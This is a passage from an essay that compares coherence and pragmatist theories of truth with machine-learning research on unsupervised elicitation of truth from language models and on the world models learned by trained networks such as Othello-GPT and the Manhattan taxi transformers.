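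*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that the gap is much wider. A probe can use any feature h that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. If the probe gives h to the "yes" statement and 1 − h to the "no" statement, the two probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the loss are zero. The loss therefore can't distinguish truth from any other way of dividing the questions in two. This is close to Newman's objection that one can always find some relation with the right structure.

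The proof doesn't show that training will find such a probe, and a simple probe may not be able to express the feature. So Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments, first asking a model whether film reviews were positive or negative, with the word "Banana" or "Shed" added at random to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, 50 percent, and many of them separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. In another experiment, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes tracked her opinion instead of the review. In a third, Alice always gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism, and almost half the CCS probes matched her wrong answers.

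Adding more rules of logic would probably exclude bananas, but Farquhar and colleagues doubt that it would exclude Alice. A model that predicts text needs to keep track of what different people, parties and cultures believe, and each of those sets of beliefs may be about as consistent as the truth. Russell had to make up a coherent alternative to the truth, but a language model may contain many. (The researchers add that their probes may have detected something simpler than Alice's opinion, namely whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end repeated the one she had used.)

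### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, used a richer kind of coherence. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for a whole set of true-or-false labels that fit together according to the model. The score of a set of labels is

α × (the sum of log P(label | its example and all the other labelled examples)) − (the number of contradictions),

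where P is the probability that the model gives to a label and α sets the balance between the two parts. The first part is high if the model can predict each label from the others, which suggests that they all express one concept. Simple rules supply the contradictions, for example that two different answers to a sum can't both be right.

The search starts with about eight random labels. At each step, it picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and fixes any contradictions this causes. It keeps the change if the score goes up. To avoid getting stuck too early, it also keeps some changes that lower the score, but does so less often as the search continues. Wen and colleagues then trained models on the resulting labels and compared them with models trained on labels from people or an answer key. The figures are percentages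 of correct answers.

| Task | CCS | ICM | Labels from people or an answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school maths problem correct? | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | (not tested) | 79.7 | 80.5 |

On the third task, ICM beat the labels from individual crowd workers, which are shown in the last column. On the fourth task, people scored only about 60 percent. ICM also did better than equally accurate labels with randomly scattered errors, so how the labels fit together mattered, as well as how many were correct.

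ICM doesn't have the symmetry that troubled CCS. Suppose ICM is labeling the claims that honesty is more harmless than lying and that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on the tests. Labeling both false is as consistent as labeling both true, but a model trained on a great deal of human writing assigns it a lower probability because it has learned how people use "harmless". Wen and colleagues found that predictability accounted for most of ICM's performance, while the rules of logic mainly stopped the search from giving every example the same label.

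The same dependence explains where ICM fails. The researchers decided that a poem was better if it mentioned the sun, and asked for the better poem in each pair without telling the model about this preference. ICM did no better than chance. Labeling poems by whether they mention the sun would be coherent, but nothing in the model connects mentioning the sun with being better. The labels also differ from independent witnesses because they all come from one network. If the network has picked up a common error, its labels will agree on that error too.

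Two papers from 2026 support this reading. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) presents a theorem that methods of this kind succeed when the pretrained model already closely approximates the process that produced the data. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when truth isn't the most prominent feature. They tested CCS, several other methods, and a less computationally demanding stand-in for ICM that repeatedly feeds a model its own labels. When they asked whether politicians' statements were factually correct, almost every method, including the stand-in, sorted the statements by political leaning instead. In a mixture of maths problems and political opinions, the methods were about as confident about the opinions as about the maths. They also did badly at spotting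 malicious computer commands after training almost entirely on safe ones. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could go unnoticed, because people would use these methods where they have no answers to check against.

*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) applies ICM to questions about opinions and values, using six models and four sets of questions. Coherent labels outperformed equally accurate ones in 23 of the 24 combinations. The exception involved the weakest model, which performed close to chance whatever labels it received. The result is a success for the method, but it makes coherence look less like a mark of truth. If the same search can recover both what people think about a political question and whether a sum is correct, it finds whichever concept the model associates with the question. Its answers are true when that concept is truth and the model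 has learned the subject well from text, much of it written by people who had observed the world.

These results don't refute the coherence theory of truth. The researchers scored every method against an answer key, and a correspondence theorist will say that the key matches the facts about the sums and the film reviews. A coherence theorist can say instead that the key is part of a much larger system of beliefs that people hold, and that "Banana" and "Shed" don't fit that system. Both theorists expect the same scores. But the coherence theorist has to appeal to the larger system every time, because in each experiment the network could be internally coherent and still get the answers wrong.

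## Pragmatism

Pragmatists explain truth by what a belief does for people, or by how it would fare in inquiry. Like coherence theorists, they object that nobody can compare a belief directly with the world. But people also act on their beliefs, and those actions can fail however well the beliefs fit together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pragmatic Theory of Truth* (2019), versions of the theory differ so much that an objection to one may not apply to another.

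### From Peirce to Rorty

Charles Sanders Peirce, an American logician and scientist, began with a rule about meaning. In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), he argued that our idea of a thing is just our idea of those of its effects that could conceivably make a practical difference. To call something hard is to say that many other substances won't scratch it. He thought that if Catholics and Protestants agree about every effect communion wine has on the senses, they only imagine that they disagree about whether it is blood.

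Peirce then applied the rule to truth. Nineteenth-century scientists measured the speed of light in several ways, for example from the eclipses of Jupiter's moons and with apparatus on Earth. Their results differed at first but moved closer together as the methods improved. Peirce concluded that truth means "the opinion which is fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate". He allowed that humans might stubbornly hold an arbitrary opinion until they died out, but the true opinion would still be the one that a later species would reach if it investigated for long enough.

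William James, a psychologist and philosopher, made pragmatism popular. In his 1907 lecture *Pragmatism's Conception of Truth*, he accepted that a true idea agrees with reality, but asked what that agreement consists of. Someone who shuts her eyes and pictures the clock on the wall may have a fair copy of its dial. Unless she is a clockmaker, she has no such copy of its mechanism, and it is hard to see how any idea could copy the spring's elasticity. James therefore held that an idea agrees with a thing mostly by leading us successfully to it or its surroundings. In his example, a starving man lost in the woods finds what looks like a cow-path, thinks there is a house at the end of it, follows it and is saved.

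Few beliefs are tested so directly. Nobody in James's audience had looked inside the clock, but they used it to time the lecture and nothing went wrong. He compared such beliefs to banknotes, which pass as long as nobody refuses them and they are backed by cash somewhere.

John Dewey preferred to speak of "warranted assertibility", the standing a claim earns through careful inquiry. He counted cooking and engine repair as inquiry, and said that a solution corresponds to a problem as a key answers to a lock. In his view, a claim is neither true nor false until inquiry settles it. Sally's belief about her marble is a problem for this view. She watched the marble go into the basket, so her belief that it was there was about as well warranted as everyday beliefs get, but it was false. Dewey could reply that she loses the warrant when she opens the basket and finds it empty, but by then her belief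 was already false.

Richard Rorty went furthest of the pragmatists. In his 1979 book *Philosophy and the Mirror of Nature*, he rejected the idea that the mind mirrors the world and suggested that truth is no more than what our peers will let us get away with saying. He later listed some ordinary uses of "true", including a cautionary one, as in "what you said is justified, but it might not be true". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his admission that he swung between reducing truth to justification and a form of minimalism. The cautionary use is a good reason to reject the reduction, since it would make no sense if being justified and being true were the same. The minimalist view makes Rorty a kind of deflationist.

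### The cannon-maker and the GPS designer

*Why I Reject the Correspondence Theory of Truth* argues for something close to James's view. A cannon-maker should use Newton's mechanics, because relativity makes the calculations harder without making the cannons better. A GPS satellite designer needs relativity, because the satellites' clocks run at a different rate from clocks on the ground. Which model is better depends on the job, and we can find out by trying. The post suggests testing which model is best at keeping people alive for 30 days by assigning each model to a different group of graduate students and counting the survivors.

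A correspondence theorist will say that success is a good, if imperfect, sign that a model represents the world accurately. According to the post, we can't know this, because checking it would require a separate way to measure accuracy, and there isn't one. The post therefore keeps success as the standard for models and drops accuracy. On this view, reality is only "a constraint on our models' efficacy" that we encounter when we act.

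One reader replied that acting on a model is just another experiment. Someone has to look at the graduate students and judge which of them are alive, and that judgement relies on models as much as reading an instrument does. This seems right, and it undermines the post's reason for thinking that success puts us in touch with the world in a way observation doesn't. In both cases, people come into contact with the world through results they didn't expect.

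The example also causes trouble for the post's conclusion. In Newton's theory, a clock in orbit keeps the same time as one on the ground, but in Einstein's it doesn't. If each theory is true for the job it suits, an engineer who does both jobs has two truths that contradict each other. She can avoid the contradiction by saying only that each theory is useful. But she can also use relativity to explain why Newton's formulas work so well for cannonballs, which move slowly compared with light, while she can't use Newton's theory to explain why GPS needs Einstein's corrections. This difference is hard to describe without saying that relativity is closer to how things are.

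### Prediction and paying rent

Gordon Worley, another LessWrong writer, defines truth by prediction rather than success. In *The Map-Territory Distinction Creates Confusion*, he proposes that beliefs are true "to the extent they predict what we experience". The map is then a set of predictions, and the territory is experience. His main argument is parsimony. Correspondence theorists have to assume a territory exists before defining truth, and each extra assumption is another chance to be wrong. He adds that we can't avoid relying on experience, because any evidence that our senses mislead us also comes through the senses.

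A claim about experience and an outside world together can't be more probable than the claim about experience alone, but correspondence theorists don't have to assume anything in particular about the territory. On their view, "there is a physical world" is true if there is one and false if there isn't. Worley's point about the senses shows where our evidence comes from, and evidence can be about something other than itself, as a footprint is evidence about a foot.

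Worley's proposal resembles a rule that Yudkowsky set out in 2007 in *Making Beliefs Pay Rent (in Anticipated Experiences)*. In its example, two people argue about whether a tree that falls in an empty forest makes a sound. Both expect to find the tree in the same place and to hear the same noise on a recorder left beside it, and neither expects an unusual reading from anyone's brain. They disagree only about a word, much like Peirce's Catholics and Protestants. Yudkowsky tells readers to ask of each belief what they expect to experience because of it, and to "evict" beliefs that imply nothing. Phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought caused fire, did badly by this test because people could use it to explain any fire after the event but never to predict one.

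Yudkowsky, however, stops short of Worley's view that a belief's truth consists only in the expectations of experience it produces. He treats those expectations as evidence that the belief is connected to the world. In the same essay, he warns against treating expectations of experience as the only legitimate beliefs. In his example, someone drops a bowling ball from a building 120 metres high and wants to know when she will hear the crash. A falling object takes the square root of 2h/g seconds to fall h metres, where g is 9.8, so the answer is about five seconds. To predict the sound precisely, she needs beliefs about gravity and the height of the building, neither of which is an expectation about a sound.

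### Comforting falsehoods and useless truths

Suppose a widow believes that her husband was always faithful. He wasn't, but she never sees the letters that prove it, and the belief comforts her for the rest of her life. James, in *On Pragmatism and the Will to Believe*, calls truth "one species of good" and says that the true is whatever proves good "in the way of belief". By that standard, her belief looks true. *But why do beliefs need to pay rent in anticipated experiences?*, a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, similarly asks why a belief can't pay its rent in comfort, popularity or confidence. Bertrand Russell objected in 1910 that calling a belief true doesn't mean the same thing as saying that it furthers our purposes. He added that it is often harder to find out whether a belief is useful than whether it is true.

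James answered that truth is what is expedient "in the long run and on the whole", and that a belief must not clash with experience or with other truths. But the widow's belief never clashes with anything she experiences. It also predicts her experiences perfectly, which makes it a problem for Worley too. James and Worley could both reply that the belief would have failed if she had opened the drawer. This reply is natural for James, who was willing to count what people could verify as well as what they do verify. It brings him close to Peirce, who would say that the belief is false because investigation would overturn it.

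Pragmatists must also explain truths that are useful to nobody by appealing to what would happen in other circumstances. James said that people store up "extra truths" because almost any fact may matter one day. Nobody will ever need to know whether Napoleon had an even number of hairs when he died, but someone who bet on it would want the right answer. Peirce considered facts that seem lost for good, such as the contents of vanished ancient books, and replied that nobody can say what science might discover in ten thousand years, or a billion. He pointed out that a few years earlier, nobody would have expected to learn what the stars are made of.

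That is a fair warning against giving up too soon, but it can't be a general solution, because the evidence may no longer exist. Future research may never reveal how many sentences Jane Austen wrote on a given day in 1807. A pragmatist can say instead that anyone who had watched her and counted would have got, say, ten. This gives the right result, but the watcher would have counted ten because Austen wrote ten. The pragmatist's definition reverses this dependence by making the truth depend on what inquiry would find.

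In the 1980s, Putnam identified truth with what people would be warranted in asserting under ideal conditions, a view he later gave up. One related difficulty was that nobody could say which conditions are ideal without either stepping outside every human point of view, which he thought impossible, or relying on their own current theory.

Many recent pragmatists no longer try to define truth. Cheryl Misak calls doing so "pointless" and asks instead what people commit themselves to when they call something true, such as giving reasons and answering objections. Huw Price argues that without the idea of truth, we could criticise speakers only for being insincere or for lacking evidence, and a disagreement between two sincere people with good evidence wouldn't matter to either of them. This account of why people need the idea is persuasive, but a correspondence theorist can accept all of it.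 It leaves open whether the widow's belief is false because of what an inquirer would find or because of what her husband did.

### The photon beyond the horizon

Yudkowsky's photon is a harder case, because nobody on Earth could ever check on it once it has crossed the cosmological horizon. He uses it in *The Useful Idea of Truth* against verificationism, the view that a sentence is meaningless unless its truth would make a difference to what we experience. In *The Fabric of Real Things*, he adds the claim that particles at the centre of the Sun briefly formed a chocolate cake on 22 March 2003, which is false but also impossible to check.

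In an earlier essay, *Belief in the Implied Invisible*, Yudkowsky gives a reason to believe in the photon that doesn't justify believing in invisible things in general. He measures the simplicity of a theory by the length of the computer program needed to simulate the world it describes. Each extra binary digit halves the theory's initial probability. Simulating a billion more galaxies takes more memory but not a longer program. A rule that deletes photons once they are out of our reach would lengthen the program. If it added 20 digits, the theory would start out about a million times less probable, and no evidence could change that ratio, because both theories predict the same observations. We therefore don't need a separate belief about the photon, since its survival follows from laws we have tested elsewhere. Swinburne had similarly argued in *Cosmological Horizons* (1966) that the laws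 of physics let us work out how a galaxy will develop after we can no longer see it.

One reader replied that if he believes nothing exists out there, he expects the same experiences as Yudkowsky, so there is no point in arguing. Yudkowsky's example of a colony ship is a good answer. Suppose people could send a ship so far that no message from the colony would ever get back. Whether that is worth doing depends on whether the colonists will go on existing. By Peirce's rule, a distinction has meaning if it could make a difference in practice, and this one plainly could. It would also affect the colonists' experience, though never ours.

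The photon case involves no colonists, so pragmatists need a different account of it. In 1878, Peirce discussed a diamond that forms inside soft cotton and burns up before anything else touches it. He said that whether to call it hard is a question about how we arrange our language, and he might have said the same about the photon. By 1905 he had changed his mind, and held that it is a real fact that the diamond would have resisted scratching. On that view, the photon exists because someone beside it could have detected it. But this raises the Austen problem again, since that person would detect the photon only because it was there.

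James can say that photons are all of a kind, and that after checking enough of them we are entitled to accept claims about the rest without checking them. This explains why people believe the photon still exists. However, the theory that photons vanish at the horizon fits everything we will ever observe equally well. James held that when two theories fit all the truths we know, we choose between them for subjective reasons such as elegance. The two theories also do equally well by Worley's standard. Whether the photon still exists would then depend partly on taste, or the question would have no answer.

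Yudkowsky also prefers the simpler theory, but he treats simplicity as a guide to what the photon is doing. He can't test that guide beyond the horizon, and someone could reasonably ask why shorter programs should be more likely to describe the world correctly. But his account at least allows that the guide could be wrong. The photon seems to me the best case for distinguishing what is true from what people could find out.

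### Does fitness beat truth?

The photon example involves a truth that makes no difference to success. Donald Hoffman, a cognitive scientist, argues that success doesn't need truth either, even in something as basic as seeing. Natural selection favours perceptions that help animals survive and breed, and he thinks accurate perceptions usually lose to ones that track only those benefits. He compares perception to a computer desktop, where a blue icon helps someone open a file even though the file isn't blue.

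*Natural Selection and Veridical Perceptions* (Mark, Marion and Hoffman, 2010) reports simulations of this idea. Agents competed for territories that held different amounts of a resource. Some agents saw the exact amounts, while others saw only a few categories tuned to what the amounts were worth. The accurate agents could die out, for instance when seeing more detail took more energy. They were also at a disadvantage when more of the resource wasn't always better, as with water, where too little means thirst and too much means drowning.

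Hoffman, Singh and Prakash described another simulation in *The Interface Theory of Perception* in 2015. Robots gathered drinks on a grid, and the payoff was highest for squares with a moderate number of cans. The robots saw only two colours, and selection determined which colour they saw for each number of cans. After many generations, the colours followed the payoff, so a square with hardly any cans looked the same as a full one.

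Prakash, Hoffman and others then proved a theorem, which they published in 2021 as *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*. It compares two ways of using the same uncertain signal. The "truth" strategy works out the most probable state of the world and acts on the payoff in that state. The "fitness" strategy acts on the average payoff over all the possible states. For example, suppose an animal has to choose between two valleys:

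| | More probable state (0.6) | Less probable state (0.4) | Payoff in the more probable state | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left valley | Stream, worth 5 | Flood, worth 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Right valley | Puddle, worth 4 | Pond, worth 9 | 4 | 6 |

The truth strategy picks the left valley and the fitness strategy picks the right one, which is better on average. If there are n possible perceptions, and we consider all possible payoffs and prior probabilities, the theorem says that the fitness strategy strictly beats the truth strategy with a probability of at least

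(n − 3)/(n − 1).

This is about 0.78 for 10 perceptions and 0.98 for 100.

The result depends heavily on what counts as the truth strategy. An animal with accurate credences about streams, floods, puddles and ponds could also work out the averages and choose the right valley. The truth strategy loses because it ignores uncertainty and acts on the best guess, which is a poor way to use accurate information. The theorem also gives no special weight to payoffs in which similar states of the world have similar consequences, although many real payoffs are like that.

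Manolo Martínez also criticised Hoffman's argument in *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth* (2019), saying that it works only for creatures that respond to a single cue. If an animal has to combine several pieces of information to work out what is useful, the best way to do so may be to form a picture of the world first. In 2022, Berke and colleagues made a related point with their own simulations. Hoffman's agents have one goal, but real animals have many, and what they see doesn't change much when their goal does. Someone who only wants a drink can manage with a single colour for drought and flood, but if she also wants to wade across the river, confusing the two could kill her. As Berke and colleagues added independent goals, the difference between perceptions tuned to payoffs and accurate ones disappeared.

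Still, Hoffman's models are a useful warning against inferring truth from success. Even if true beliefs help people get what they want, people who get what they want may not have true beliefs. The robots do well even though they can't tell one can from ten. Success at many unrelated tasks is much better evidence of an accurate map than success at one.

It is less clear that the robots get anything wrong. On Millikan's account, their colours represent whatever selection used them to track. That is the payoff, and they represent it accurately. James could go further and say that perceptions that work so well are true. Hoffman can't accept that, because fitness can beat truth only if the two are different. His argument depends on something like the correspondence theory, which pragmatists reject.

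Hoffman concludes that space, time and physical objects are part of the desktop. This seems to undermine his premises, since biologists learned about evolution by looking at fossils and living animals. He replies that the theorem needs only mathematics and the abstract principle that whatever copies itself more successfully will spread. He adds that selection may have treated our capacity for logic and mathematics differently from our senses. This reply protects the theorem, which would hold in any world, but not the claim that it applies to us, because the evidence that human eyes evolved, and under what conditions, comes from using them. Hoffman could instead argue by reductio that biologists who trust their senses end up with a theory that implies they shouldn't. But that conclusion also depends on his assumptions about payoffs and strategies, which biologists could reject much more easily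 than the fossil evidence.

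## World models in trained networks

Animals with many goals seem to need more accurate perceptions than animals with one. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind prove something similar about artificial agents. An agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works, whatever the agent's design. The paper answers the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so an agent can act intelligently by reacting to it without an internal map.

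"World model" is a loose term. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), researchers use it for video generators and learned simulators, among other things. Richens and colleagues use it more specifically to mean a set of estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one state of the environment to another.

### The general-agents theorem

The theorem concerns an environment with a finite number of states, in which the agent chooses between at least two actions at each step. Let P be the probability that a particular action, taken in state s, leads to state s′. These probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. It always sees which state it is in, and its next action depends only on its goal and what has happened so far.

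A goal is a series of steps to complete in order, such as going to the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such series. The number of steps in the longest series is the goal's depth. The agent doesn't have to be perfect. If its failure rate δ is 0.25, and the best possible agent would achieve some goal with a probability of 0.8, this agent must achieve it with a probability of at least 0.6. It has to meet this standard for every goal up to some depth n, where n is greater than 1. The theorem says that the agent's choices then determine an estimate of P whose error is at most

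√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

If P is 0.5, the error is at most 0.1 for a perfect agent with a maximum goal depth of 51. If the agent succeeds only a quarter as often as the best possible one, the limit rises to 0.2, but increasing the depth to 201 brings it back to 0.1. Even an unreliable agent therefore needs an accurate map if it pursues long enough goals. The theorem requires much less knowledge of rare events. If P is 0.001, the perfect agent's error can be as large as 0.006, so it may know almost nothing about that event.

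The proof works by offering the agent choices between two goals. Suppose a robot pushes a sticky door that opens on 70 percent of pushes. A researcher who has never seen the door asks the robot to push it ten times and achieve one of two results, either that the door opens at most r times or that it opens more than r times. The robot must commit to one with its first action. Since it can't affect how often the door opens, it should choose the more probable result. The door opens more than six times with probability 0.65 and at most seven times with probability 0.62, so as the researcher raises r, a perfect robot switches from "more than r" to "at most r" when r reaches 7. From this switch, the researcher can infer that the door opens on about seven pushes in ten, and can get a more precise estimate by asking for more pushes.

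An imperfect robot may switch at the wrong point, but only where the two results are about equally likely. With a failure rate of 0.4, it could still choose "more than seven", because that result's probability of 0.38 is just over 60 percent of the other result's 0.62. It couldn't choose "more than eight", which has a probability of only 0.15.

The theorem doesn't apply to short-sighted agents, which only have to achieve things with their next action. A robot that has to turn on a light this way needs to know that pressing the switch works more often than pulling it, but not how often either works. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind can make the same choices whatever the value of any given P, so nobody can work out P from its choices.

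They also tested the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to any of them. The estimates were still good on average, and the average error roughly halved when the agent could handle goals four times as deep.

### What the theorem takes for granted

The theorem assumes that someone has already divided the world into states and defined the agent's goals in terms of them. This avoids Newman's objection that one can always find some relation with the right structure, because the states and actions are fixed before anyone compares the map with the territory. But it also means the theorem doesn't explain how an agent divides up the world for itself.

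The proof also doesn't show that the agent uses a map. It would apply to an enormous table that listed a good action for every goal and every history. Someone could work out the probabilities from the table, but looking up an action wouldn't involve them. Richens and colleagues say they have proved only that the agent's choices encode a world model, not that the agent plans with it.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and may act at random, provided the failure rate is below one half. The result even covers an agent that sees nothing, because its goals concern the real states. The robot still has to choose correctly between "at most seven" and "more than seven" if it can never see the door. Cifuentes points out that an agent whose goals concerned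 only its own observations wouldn't need to know about the world behind them.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, reaches a similar conclusion for agents that do well on average. When different hidden mechanisms can produce the same observations, an agent needs only the distinctions that its tasks test in order to succeed. No task could test whether a photon survives beyond the cosmological horizon, so an agent could be as successful as possible and still be wrong about it.

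The demand for competence at every goal is also unrealistic. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that if an agent is imperfect and chooses its actions based only on the current state, then for any fixed failure rate below 1, the agent will exceed that rate on some sufficiently deep goal. They propose checking an agent's map one transition at a time. An agent that shops online may have accurate expectations about logging in and paying but be quite wrong about pages it never needs. But their procedure compares the agent's estimate with the true probability, so it can only certify parts of the map where people already know that probability.

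### Three claims about Othello

Researchers can use the theorem to infer a map from what an agent does, but they can also look inside a network. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network called Othello-GPT on lists of moves from Othello, a game in which two players place discs on a board of 64 squares. It learned to predict the next move without being shown the board or the rules, and nearly all its predictions were legal moves. Using a probe, the researchers could read the position of the discs from the network's activations. When they altered the activations to represent a different position, its predictions changed to suit the new position.

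These results support three claims: that the network predicts well, that something inside it matches the board, and that it uses this to make its predictions. A successful probe is evidence for the match, but it might pick up information that the network ignores. The result also depends on how researchers describe the board, since later probes gave different results when they labelled each disc as the current player's or the opponent's instead of by colour. The best evidence that the network uses the information comes from altering its activations.

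Good predictions alone show little about a network's map. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows until it is full. A program that ignores the game and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions, because the columns are rarely full. A network would have captured the rules completely if it allowed exactly the legal moves after every possible sequence, but it may be right nearly all the time and still be far from capturing them.

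### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues tested this with taxi routes. They represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets, and trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict a taxi's next turn. Each training route gave a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. The networks never saw a map. One trained on 2.9 million shortest routes, another on 31 million routes that were shortest after the researchers randomly changed the distances to imitate traffic, and another on 91 million random walks.

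All three networks gave valid directions between new pairs of places at least 96 percent of the time. The one trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97 percent of the time. A probe could usually identify the intersection the taxi had reached.

The researchers then compared different routes. If two taxis with the same destination reach the same intersection by different roads, the same onward routes are open to both, so a network with a consistent map should treat them alike. It should also distinguish taxis at different intersections when a route open to one is closed to the other. Finally, the researchers created detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with a random legal one that still let the taxi reach its destination.

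| Scores out of 100 | Shortest routes | Changed distances | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe finds the current intersection | 91 | 92 | 99 |
| Treats the same place alike | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| Recognises what distinguishes two places | 20 | 24 | 100 |
| Valid routes without detours | 99 | 96 | 99 |
| Valid routes with detours on 1% of turns | 69 | 52 | 99 |
| Valid routes with detours on 10% of turns | 8 | 3 | 100 |
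| Valid routes with detours on 75% of turns | 0 | 0 | 74 |

The network trained on shortest routes appeared to navigate expertly until it was forced off course, and then it could not recover. The network trained on random walks was better at recovering, probably because its training data included many roads that a sensible driver would not choose. Even so, its success rate fell to 51 percent when the researchers replaced three-quarters of its turns with detours, each time choosing the legal turn to which the network had assigned the lowest probability.

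The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by each network's routes, adding a false street only when a route couldn't fit onto the real ones. Even for the network trained on random walks, the map included streets labeled northwest that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. A few errors in otherwise correct directions wouldn't explain this, because when the researchers added errors to valid routes at the same rate as the network's, the resulting map was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the networks were very far from recovering Manhattan's street map.

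### A good map and a lost driver

A person may take impossible turns because their map is bad or because they have lost their place on a good one. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) examined the activations of the network trained on random walks and found that it had a good map.

The researchers averaged the activations at each intersection to find its characteristic pattern. For 99.6 percent of intersections, they could use these patterns to tell that the taxi was there with at least 90 percent accuracy. To test for streets, they inserted the pattern for one intersection, gave the network a direction and checked which pattern grew most. The pattern for the correct next intersection grew most 76.6 percent of the time and was among the top five 93.3 percent of the time.

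They also showed that the network uses this map. When a taxi was one turn from its destination, they replaced the network's pattern for the taxi's intersection with the pattern for another intersection, where the destination was also one turn away but in a different direction. The network then chose the right turn for the new intersection in 93 percent of 200 cases, compared with 8 percent when they used patterns for random intersections and none when they made no replacement. The network also represents the direction of the destination. When the researchers removed this representation, the network still made legal turns but became much worse at reaching distant places.

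The network makes mistakes when it loses track of the taxi's position. The patterns for thousands of intersections share a small part of its activation space and interfere with one another. Late in a long ride, the signal for the correct intersection can become so weak that the pattern for another one replaces it, and the network then makes a turn that would be legal there. The original map-drawing test produced many such rides because it typically started taxis 32 turns from their destinations, compared with nine in training. When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the correct signal during the rides, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 percent, and success on a test with detours rose from 63.1 to 71.9 percent. This is good evidence for their explanation, although many detours still ended in failure.

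This overturns the 2024 conclusion for the network trained on random walks, but not for the other two. The network trained on shortest routes finds them almost perfectly, yet its map seems to be very poor, since Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7 percent of intersections in it. The earlier probe's score of 91 counted correct answers over all the test examples, so it could be high even if many intersections were hard to identify.

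A network can also drive better without having a more accurate map. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that adding layers to these networks helped a great deal, while making the layers wider hardly helped. When Beckmann and colleagues compared two networks with 48 layers, both trained on random walks, the narrower one succeeded on 77.5 percent of detour rides and the wider one on 63.1 percent. The narrower one drove better because it lost its position less often, even though the streets in its map were slightly less accurate.

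Beckmann and colleagues could also read the latitude and longitude of each intersection very accurately from its pattern. They don't claim that the network uses this information, because they didn't test whether changing it would affect the taxi's turns. The network may therefore encode the city's layout without using it to choose turns.

### Kepler's orbits and Newton's law

Kepler could predict where planets would be by treating their orbits as ellipses. Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity, F = Gm₁m₂/r², which gives the force between two masses at a distance r. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law. They trained a transformer with 109 million adjustable parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems were almost perfect,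 with an R² above 0.9999. (R² measures how well predictions fit, and 1 is a perfect fit.)

They then trained the model a little further to output forces instead of positions. If it had already learned Newton's law, a few examples should have been enough. For our own solar system, they gave it the correct force at 1 percent of the points, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They also trained it on forces from thousands of other systems and used a program to search for a short formula that fitted its predictions. Five samples of these predictions gave five different formulas, all of them nonsense. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one mass, and not on distance. When they repeated the search with a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities, it found Newton's law every time.

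This comparison isn't entirely fair, because a planet's mass hardly affects its orbit around a much heavier sun. The network could learn very little about that mass from the planet's positions, even though the force depends on it. But this can't explain the failure in our solar system, where the researchers rescaled each planet's forces so that its mass made no difference.

More generally, the test is limited because it measures what a network learns easily from new examples, which may differ from what it already contains. The researchers took networks that could predict legal moves in Othello and trained them to output the whole board. The networks often got some discs wrong, but the incorrect board still had exactly the same legal moves as the real one. They seemed to have learned as much about the board as their original task required.

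The orbit network may similarly have learned something other than forces. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, first identified a problem with how the network received positions. The original study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own symbol, so the network had to learn from the data which intervals were next to each other, and it did this badly. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up. They then varied how many past positions the network could see, and used probes to look for forces and for the dimensions of the ellipse.

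| Positions the network could see | R² for forces | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Newton's law needs only two positions, because together they give the planet's approximate speed and direction, and the latest one gives the force. A network given 100 positions can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve. It also predicts better, because a fit to many points is less sensitive to errors in any one of them.

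These results change what the earlier failure means. A network can lack Newton's law and still contain something that matches the orbits, since the planets really do move in ellipses. Kepler's map and Newton's map are both accurate, but they represent different things, like a road map and a geological map. If truth were only success at prediction, Kepler's map would be the truer one here. Newton's is more useful for situations outside the training data, such as the Sun losing half its mass. Liu and colleagues expect a network with Newton's law to do better in such situations, but they present this as speculation.

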